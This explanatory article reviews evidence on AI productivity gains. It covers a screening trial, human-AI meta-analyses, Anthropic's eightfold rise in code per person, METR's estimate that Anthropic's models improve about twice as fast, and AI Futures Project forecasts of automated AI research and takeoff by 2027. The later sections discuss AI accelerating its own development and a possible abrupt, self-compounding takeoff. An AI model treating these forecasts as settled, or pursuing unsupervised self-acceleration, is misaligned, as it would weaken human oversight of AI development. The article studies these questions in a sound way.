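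Screening also had a spare step to remove, because two radiologists had been reading each scan. In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every scan, and when the software failed, as it did for 342 women, the scan went to two radiologists as before. Many office workers do a task alone and nobody repeats it. When AI takes over such a task, the worker's own check may be the only human step left, and without it nobody would notice an error. An agent that fails halfway through a long project is also much harder to replace than software that fails on one scan.

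The trial took nearly five years, from the first woman's enrollment in April 2021 to the final results in January 2026. If an office tested a language model for that long, the model would be several generations out of date by the end. Many offices could get useful results sooner, because they would not have to wait two years for errors to appear. For example, an insurer that handles thousands of similar claims a week could randomly send some low-risk claims to one reviewer instead of two, then audit a sample from each group.

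The long-term effect on the remaining experts is less certain. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop. But if the doctors lost skill, a radiologist who is the only human reader may also gradually become less able to catch what the AI misses. People who rely heavily on automation already tend to do worse when it fails.

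### Do the results hold for current models?

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis ended in mid-2023, and most did not use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. A more capable model might give people better explanations of its output or more useful advice, so people working with AI might now outperform either one alone.

The newer evidence does not support this so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to 0.20. The confidence intervals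 in the two analyses overlap, so the loss has not clearly grown or shrunk.

This may not hold for the newest models. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so few of them can have tested the systems of late 2026. The agents may also have made mistakes, although a second AI found no wrong figures in the sample of 30 papers it checked.

Sánchez reports that in one of the few trials on open-ended medical reasoning, doctors scored 76% on written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors missed most of the improvement the model could have given them. On cases like these, a better model might score higher without improving doctors' scores much.

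A loss of this kind can also be an argument for much larger speedups. If the AI is reliably better alone than with a person's help, an organisation that lets it work alone improves the results and saves all of that person's time. But the organisation has to know in advance which tasks the AI does better alone, and written test cases may leave out much of what a doctor learns from a patient.

Dividing the work seems more promising than having a person approve each answer. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis set this division in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance. The 2026 comparison is also only suggestive, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

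The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Pooling separate diagnoses from people and AI was more accurate than using either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes that partly cancelled out. Pooling avoids the problem of a person misjudging when to trust the AI, but someone still has to diagnose every case, so it improves accuracy without saving that person's time.

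## Anthropic in 2026: eight times the code, about twice the pace

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. In November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. This is the strongest evidence so far that large speedups have occurred, although it comes from one company whose staff build the tools they use and do much of their work in code.

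The figures of eight and two measure different things. Converting one to the other requires estimating how much more research people complete when they write more code, and how much faster models improve when people complete more research.

### Where the eightfold figure comes from

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code per person stayed level for four years and began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. According to Kwa, who analysed the figures in July, code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025.

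The figure is an average across everyone who had contributed code in the previous 12 months, so a few very prolific people may account for much of the rise. Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality. Still, the company doesn't reward people for writing more lines, and many of its staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their colleagues'.

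Some of the new code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that made one type of error a thousand times rarer in Anthropic's API, the service that connects other software to Claude. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's normal work.

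### From more code to more research

Kwa treats research as a combination of code and everything else researchers do, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. Suppose AI raises code output by a factor $M$ and doesn't help with anything else. If $\beta$ is the share of time that went to coding before AI, the simplest standard model gives

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

$U$ is the factor by which each researcher's output rises. If researchers spend half their time coding, $U$ is $8^{0.5}$, about 2.83. Extra code has diminishing returns because the other work hasn't grown with it, so doubling the code raises output by only 41%.

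Kwa's assumption that coding took half of researchers' time before AI is roughly the median of what people told him they found reasonable, and he is quite unsure about it. If the share was a third, researchers' output has only doubled, but if it was two thirds, their output has quadrupled.

Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 2 when coding takes half the time. The estimate of 2.83 is higher because that limit applies to people who keep the same mix of work. Anthropic's researchers now write much more code relative to everything else, and the extra code has some value.

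### How well code can replace other work

The elasticity of substitution describes how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. It is zero for left and right shoes, since an extra left shoe is useless without a right one, and very high for butter and margarine. If AI cuts the time it takes to write a given amount of code by 1% relative to other work, an elasticity of 2 means researchers raise the ratio of code to other work by about 2%. The formula above assumes an elasticity of 1, which means people keep spending the same share of their time on coding.

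Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI research, so Kwa tried a range of values. For each one, he calculated how much faster coding must have become for researchers to produce eight times as much code.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
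| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Total output rises by about the same amount whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding enormously faster. They use the hours they save for other work. If code is a good substitute, AI has helped less with each hour of coding, but researchers spend nearly all their time coding.

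The close agreement is partly luck, because the elasticity makes almost no difference when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 ($e^2$), and 8 is close to that. If researchers were merging 20 times as much code, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give estimates from 3.4 to 6.0. The method will therefore become less precise if code output keeps growing.

The eightfold figure also rules out very low elasticities, provided people write only code worth their time. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could at most double their useful code before the other work held them back. But someone who is sure the proportions are nearly fixed could conclude instead that much of the new code wasn't worth writing.

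### Is the new code worth as much as the old?

AI probably speeds up writing simple, low-stakes code more than writing code for an expensive training run, so Kwa assumed that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If low-stakes code took up 90% of coding time before AI, it is now 9.4 times faster to write, and high-stakes code is 2.1 times faster. Researchers' output then rises by a factor of 2.33. If low-stakes code took up 30%, the factor is 2.66. His central guess for the effect of coding agents is a factor of about 2.5.

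Claude may also use more lines than a person would to do the same job. Kwa calculated that ten developers in METR's early 2025 trial wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per change when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If AI has lengthened Anthropic's code by the same factor, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4 times, and the estimate that allows for uneven code falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that wordiness explains more of the increase than this, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was only 2.5 times the old level. But if researchers no longer have time to read the code, it could be getting longer without their noticing.

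Concise code can also be nearly useless. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and completely reworking a project's statistical methods for a single check. The formula already assumes that extra code is worth less, so it needs a further correction only if people write more low-value code than it predicts. They might, because coding with an agent can be fun. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI speeds up coding further.

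Nate Rush of METR agrees that researchers' output may have doubled but gives these problems more weight. He suggests that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, researchers are producing closer to 2.5 times as much useful code. The formula then puts their overall output at only about 1.6 times its earlier level. If coding originally took half of researchers' time, the estimate reaches 2 only if the code they now produce is worth at least four times what they produced before.

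On the other hand, all these estimates leave out any help AI gives with the rest of a researcher's job. If AI made people 1.3 times as fast at everything besides coding, the original estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

Claude helps with some of that work. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended judged the answers. Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic's staff were using by early 2026, suggested a better next step than the researcher's 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Researchers' judgment therefore still seems to matter, at least when they are on the right track.

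### Old tasks, new tasks and value

As in the earlier example of an engineer who writes documents and code, AI can speed up the tasks someone used to do by less than the ones she chooses to do now. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that under certain conditions

$$\text{speedup on old tasks} \le \text{value gain} \le \text{speedup on new tasks}$$

Suppose a researcher used to spend four hours a day coding and four hours on other work, and AI makes her eight times faster at coding. Her old day's work now takes half an hour of coding plus four hours of other work, a speedup of 1.78. If she still divides her day equally, she produces code that would once have taken 32 hours. Including the four hours of other work, her new day's work would take 36 hours without AI, a speedup of 4.5. Her value gain is between the two, at 2.83 under Kwa's formula.

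Her gain is at least 1.78 because she could keep her old mix of work and do 1.78 times as much of it, and she would choose a different mix only if it was worth more. Her gain can't exceed 4.5 because she could do all her new work in 36 hours without AI, and could probably use those hours for something more valuable. This assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that she divides her time to get the most value. If she codes mainly for fun, for example, her gain could be below 1.78.

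The gap between value and the speedup on new tasks is widest for "Cadillac tasks", which people skipped before AI made them faster to do. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks may partly explain why workers say they are two to ten times as productive while national productivity grows only modestly.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers. It asked about value in three ways, including how many people with the same skills but no AI it would take to replace the respondent on their team. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2. When METR asked about speed, the median was 3.

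Value gains were smaller than speedups, as expected from the ordering if people think of their new tasks when they answer questions about speed. METR had expected a larger difference, because a small amount of new work can greatly inflate a speedup.

On one of the value questions, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR considers such figures plausible but thinks respondents may have overestimated. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in the early 2025 trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

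Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may be unusual. Most respondents also worked outside the leading AI companies, and AI may help them less or more than it helps people at Anthropic.

In a March poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median answer was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The poll asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now instead. Code output that quarter was 5.8 times the old level, which in the example above gives a value gain of 2.4 and a speedup on new tasks of 3.4. The median answer is closer to the second figure, which fits METR's suspicion. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat below 4. METR (2026) had also judged that survey results in the company's February risk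 report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing.

### From faster researchers to faster research

If researchers work 2.83 times as fast but have the same chips for their experiments, the research programme speeds up by less. Kwa converts one speedup into the other with a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

$$R = U^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

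Here $R$ is the R&D speedup, $U$ is the labour speedup and $C$ is the increase in computing power. Holding computing power constant ($C = 1$) isolates the effect of AI. A labour speedup of 2.83 then becomes an R&D speedup of 1.77, and Kwa's central guess of 2.5 becomes about 1.66.

The exponents are rough. A labour exponent of 0.4 would give an R&D speedup of 1.5, and an exponent of 0.7 would give 2.1. In this rule, a labour speedup of 2.83 means that everyone does everything 2.83 times as fast. Hiring 2.83 times as many people would help less, because more people would have to coordinate.

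The conversion may explain why Anthropic wrote in April that it was still "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress with AI, even if individual researchers were producing more than twice as much. By Greenblatt's rule, a doubling requires people to work about 3.5 times as fast. Kwa thinks they would reach that speed only if AI automated more than 90% of coding. He still doesn't find the lower R&D figure reassuring, because computing power is tripling every year. That alone raises the research input about 1.6-fold a year, and AI's contribution is added to it.

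### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Code output and surveys are indirect evidence about the pace of research. To measure it more directly, METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR's list of the data it saw, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

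The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR settled on about 2 after considering evidence it could not publish, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

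The acceleration is also hard to see in the scores of Anthropic's public models. Mowshowitz notes that these scores could reflect a single jump when the company introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the scores of unreleased models makes this explanation much less likely.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. Based on that guess, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast as before. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, so the acceleration does not mean that AI is improving itself unaided.

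Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of it was open to several interpretations. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions, and that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

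There is little sign that Anthropic exaggerated AI's effect in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but in the private version it said it was plausible that the company had passed that level. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models may already have crossed its early warning threshold in July.

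### Do the two estimates agree?

If METR is right, researchers may have sped up far more than the code figures suggest. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If only the search for better algorithms has accelerated, it must be going more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Because it is uncertain how much of the acceleration comes from AI, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

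She then assumes that finding better algorithms depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. The labour speedup is then the square of the speedup in algorithms, or between 4 and 9. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so labour must keep growing to sustain the faster pace. Cotra suggests the current labour speedup may be about 10, though she is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

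The reverse calculation, starting from Kwa's July figure, gives a much smaller acceleration. If better algorithms used to supply half to two thirds of the improvement in models, and researchers now find them 1.77 times as fast, the overall pace rises by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. This is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 but below its central estimate.

Several things could explain the difference. AI may help with much more than code, and Anthropic's staff have had better models since the second quarter. Or AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Outsiders can't easily judge this because Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% figure.

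### What time horizons predicted at Anthropic

These gains were partly foreseeable from time horizons. According to Anthropic, its models went from completing four-minute tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks about two years later. In mid-2025, AI was slowing down experienced open-source developers. Someone who dismissed the trend for that reason would have badly underestimated how much AI could help Anthropic a year later.

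The size and timing of the gains were much harder to predict. While horizons grew 180-fold, code per person rose at most eightfold and output per researcher perhaps 2.5-fold. Code per person stayed level through 2024, even though horizons were already growing exponentially. It then more than tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same months, the horizon of Anthropic's best model also more than tripled, from under five hours to at least 16. A forecast based on the earlier relationship between horizons and code would have missed the later surge.

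METR's assessment is not an independent test of whether longer horizons make people faster, because its capabilities index and time horizons both measure performance on well-specified tasks. When the doubling time of horizons falls from seven months to 3.6, they grow 1.9 times as fast, the same ratio METR found with the index. Both figures probably reflect the same acceleration in AI progress. If AI caused most of that acceleration, it is helping to lengthen its own horizons, but we can't infer from that how much time any particular worker saves.

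The gains may also be much smaller where people write less code. If coding takes up only a tenth of a job, then by the formula, an eightfold increase in code raises output by 23%.

Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic as the amount of code has grown. Claude now checks every proposed change before anyone can merge it. Anthropic estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People or other tests would have had to catch the rest.

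## How one takeoff model moved from time horizons to measured speedup

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes a model of when AI will automate its own development. In December 2025 the model's forecast dates depended on METR's time horizons. By August 2026 its authors gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. In November they moved their forecasts to 2027, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

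The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table shows the dates by which two of the model's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thought there was a 50% chance it would be reached.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
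| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Time horizons |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Speedup, with horizons and revenue |

### From a time horizon to a date

The model measures AI progress in effective compute, which is the computing power a company would need to train an equally good AI with present-day methods. Effective compute grows when companies use more chips and when better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

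*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains how the December version estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive. The authors extrapolated METR's trend and guessed which time horizon an Automated Coder would have, which gave them the effective compute it would need. They then simulated how soon a leading company would reach that level, allowing for limits on chip supply and for the help AI gives along the way.

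Kokotajlo was unsure whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. He and his colleagues also had to decide whether each doubling of the horizon takes as much progress as the last. They preferred to assume that each takes less, because they reasoned that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

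These two choices affect each other. Suppose the best 80% horizon is half an hour and the next doubling takes 5.5 months, the authors' estimate at the time. The table shows how long AI would take to reach three possible horizons, with a year of work counted as 2,000 hours. It leaves out changes in computing power and any help from AI.

| 80% horizon needed | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Each takes the same time | Each takes 10% more time |
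|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.7 years | 3.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 3 years | 3.5 years | 6.2 years | 12.1 years |
| 100 years | 3.9 years | 8.5 years | 22.4 years |

If doublings get easier, it hardly matters whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three years or 100, because the horizon rises so steeply near the end, but if they get harder, requiring 100 years instead of three adds a decade. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa writes that this one parameter could move the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Model from 2028 to 2049. Past data don't show whether doublings will get easier or harder, since curves with very different futures fit METR's measurements about equally well.

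A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a superintelligence would be a finite system, so its time horizon might reach 10,000 years but could never be infinite. One of the model's developers agreed that steady exponential growth is much more common in general, but still thought METR's trend should speed up. The question is hard to settle partly because nobody has a clear idea of what a 10,000-year task would be.

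### Longer horizons bring the date forward

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved both forecasts about a year and a half earlier. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons seen since 2024, and METR's revised task suite showed a steeper trend than the old one. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

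Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The change may well have been sensible, but no measurement connected either horizon to full coding automation.

### Extrapolating the speedup instead

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They kept time horizons as one of three ways to estimate when one would arrive. The other two were the leading AI company's revenue and how much AI speeds up its programmers, and they gave the speedup the most weight. Kokotajlo had already written the previous December that he would rather extrapolate coding speedup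 if the data existed.

Their simplest version assumes that the speedup minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Subtracting 1 leaves only the gain from AI, so a speedup of 1.0, which means no effect, counts as zero. If the speedup is $U_0$ today and an Automated Coder corresponds to $U_{AC}$, the time left is

$$t = d \times \log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

where $d$ is the doubling time. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speedup at the Automated Coder milestone at 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

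The authors mention other plausible values for each input. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Date of Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Speedup of 32 needed, as in the full model | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Current speedup of 4, from Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |
| Current speedup of 1.04, from METR's second developer experiment | April 2030 |

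The model's forecast now depends little on the speedup that an Automated Coder requires, which is an improvement on the horizon version, but it depends heavily on the current speedup. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on the current speedup, because METR thinks its result is probably too low.

The doubling time is also uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speedup on coding rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain, which is the speedup minus one, grew from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues raise this to 3.5 months because the survey's last model, Mythos Preview, was further ahead than Anthropic's long-term trend suggests. Staff probably overstate how much AI helps them, but this affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration changes. If people always report three times their real gain, the reported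 gain doubles at the same rate as the real one. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to researchers who think the speedup is growing more slowly.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which he and his colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak support, because he chose the inputs for all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed what they already thought, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

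### A model with no horizon in it

Kwa had dropped time horizons six months earlier. His February model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its central quantity is $f$, the share of AI research work that AI can do. People work only on the rest and never have to wait for the AI, so

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

This is Amdahl's law for the case where the automated part takes no time. Computing power still limits the result. In Kwa's model, research output rises with labour raised to a power between about 0.1 and 0.35, because additional labour has diminishing returns and competes for the same chips. The last column uses an exponent of 0.2 and holds the number of chips fixed.

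| Share of work automated ($f$) | Speedup of human labour | Speedup of research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.5 |

Raising the automated share of work, $f$, from 0.5 to 0.9 makes people five times as fast, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 makes them ten times as fast again. Small errors in $f$ therefore change the speedup a great deal when $f$ is close to 1. At 0.98 the speedup is 50, while at 0.99 it is 100. The work left at that stage is also likely to include checking and deciding what to do next, which are hard to count as shares of a job.

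Kwa assumes that $f$ follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effective compute grows. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then multiplies the odds $f/(1-f)$ by the same factor. But the speedup minus 1 is exactly those odds:

$$\frac{1}{1-f} - 1 = \frac{f}{1-f}$$

So if effective compute grows at a steady rate, the speedup minus 1 doubles at regular intervals, as in the August extrapolation. The two methods share the same assumption about how automation proceeds.

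Kwa and Kokotajlo differ in how fast they expect the gain from AI to grow. Kwa assumed that algorithms were improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold. With his range for how quickly capability turns into automation, the gain would double every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end of that range. This is one reason Kwa's median date for 99% automation was around 2032. Another is that 99% automation means a speedup of 100 instead of 20.

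Kwa deliberately made conservative assumptions, including that AI never automates everything. In most of his simulations, research output still rose 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

### Is speedup any easier to measure?

Kwa expected even rough estimates of speedup to narrow the range of dates much more than horizons could. One of the AI Futures Model's authors doubted this, because there was so little evidence about the current speedup or its trend.

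Kwa replied that the little evidence they had was already informative. He argued that if AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, which corresponds to a speedup of 1.6, automation would be rising too fast for the latest dates in the AI Futures Model to be plausible. He had taken the 1.6 from the model's website, but the author answered that it was out of date and should have been 1.8.

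That correction matters because the forecast is sensitive to the starting speedup. If the odds of automation keep growing at the same yearly rate, a speedup of 1.6 at the start of 2026 leads to 95% automation in December 2029, while a speedup of 1.8 leads to 95% automation 15 months earlier, in September 2028. METR's second developer experiment, the best trial available at the time, could only narrow the speedup for returning developers to between 0.92 and 1.6.

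The two sides ended up agreeing that speedup could plausibly be the better basis for a forecast by the end of 2026, though they may have differed on how likely that was. Kwa also argued that the authors' guesses about horizons had no empirical basis either, so a rough estimate of the right quantity was better than a precise measurement of something else.

The AI Futures Project concedes on its blog that *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, because METR's first developer trial had not come out yet.

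Newer surveys disagree even more widely. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them 12 times as fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks this can't be right. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount. From this and a similar question about computing power, Tadepalli derives a speedup of only about 1.3.

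The August formula's result depends heavily on which of these figures it starts from. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, going from 12 to 20 takes four months, while going from 1.3 to 20 takes two and a half years. Neither starting point is reliable. The Anthropic figure comes from emoji reactions to Slack messages. OpenAI's survey compared its best AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. The surveys were also about research in general, whereas the formula is about coding.

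### The move to 2027

Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI based on METR's assessment, which surprised them. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November.

All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and the other two expected it later. The authors also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

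They reached 2027 in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's research judgment at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Extrapolating self-reported speedup gives the latest date, and is closest to the method the forecasters had favoured in August. Their forecasts moved mainly because of METR's estimate of how fast the whole company was progressing. That estimate has the large advantage of not requiring them to infer the pace of research from one person's speedup, but much of the evidence for how much AI contributed to the company's progress is redacted.

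The February date deserves the most caution. It comes from running the existing model many times and keeping only the runs that show the observed acceleration. Almost none do, so the forecast depends on a few unusual runs that may match the present for the wrong reasons. Also requiring the acceleration to have been only 1.2 in May moved the date later. An investigation into why the model had been wrong reached no strong conclusions.

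Others have updated less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Does takeoff start later than horizons suggest?

If an AI with a long time horizon speeds up people's work only a little, it also does little to speed up the development of its successor. A forecaster who infers speedup directly from the horizon will then predict takeoff too early.

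The effect can be large. Suppose the next milestone needs four years of progress at the old pace. If AI makes research 1.5 times as fast on average along the way, the milestone arrives in about two years and eight months. At 1.1 times as fast, it arrives almost a year later.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast for an AI somewhat stronger than an Automated Coder from January 2027, in the model behind *AI 2027*, to December 2031, in its December 2025 model. The project attributes about two of those five years to AI having less effect on research before it fully automates coding. This is partly because it expected smaller speedups and partly because it corrected how the old model treated ideas getting harder to find.

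The expectation that speedup will lag behind time horizons looks right for 2025, when experienced developers were working more slowly with AI while horizons grew quickly. It looks much less right by late 2026. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the acceleration at Anthropic is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which its authors had since concluded was too fast.

Time horizons on real work seem to be far behind that scenario. Naam finds that, at 80% reliability, the scenario's horizons are 111 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 114 times as long as those inside Google. He takes this as evidence against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. But if METR is right about Anthropic, research can speed up a great deal while AI still fails at many long tasks, perhaps because researchers choose what to delegate and fix the failures. Anthropic may also be ahead of OpenAI and Google.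 Naam's criticism applies more directly to the horizon-based versions of the AI Futures Model than to the November forecasts, which depend much less on horizons.

Tadepalli suggests that faster growth in computing power for experiments could explain some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He calculates that if Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, this alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast. AI's share of the acceleration would then be smaller, but dividing a twofold acceleration by 1.24 still leaves a factor of 1.6 to explain.

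### Is the last step steeper?

The same gap might make the end of takeoff more abrupt. As long as people instruct agents and check and repair their work, the time they spend limits how fast research can go. When people no longer do this work, that limit disappears all at once, even if the AI has not improved.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of human work without AI. An AI can do the work in two hours, but people spend ten hours instructing it, checking its work and fixing its mistakes. The second column adds 20 hours of experiments that must run on the company's chips.

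| | Project with no experiments | Project with 20 hours of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 100 hours | 120 hours |
| AI with human oversight | 12 hours | 32 hours |
| AI alone | 2 hours | 22 hours |

Removing the people makes the project six times faster if it involves no experiments, but only 1.45 times faster if it does, because most of the remaining time is spent waiting for chips to run them. The speedup from removing people therefore depends on how much of the research consists of waiting for computers.

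### Limits from computing power

Nobody knows which column better describes AI research. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for earlier automation but only moderate evidence for a self-accelerating takeoff, because limited computing power could still cap the pace at several times today's. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers could not discover or use them without more chips. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks in the coming year, but was not confident.

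Cotra gives the argument for a steeper path. Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. If this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

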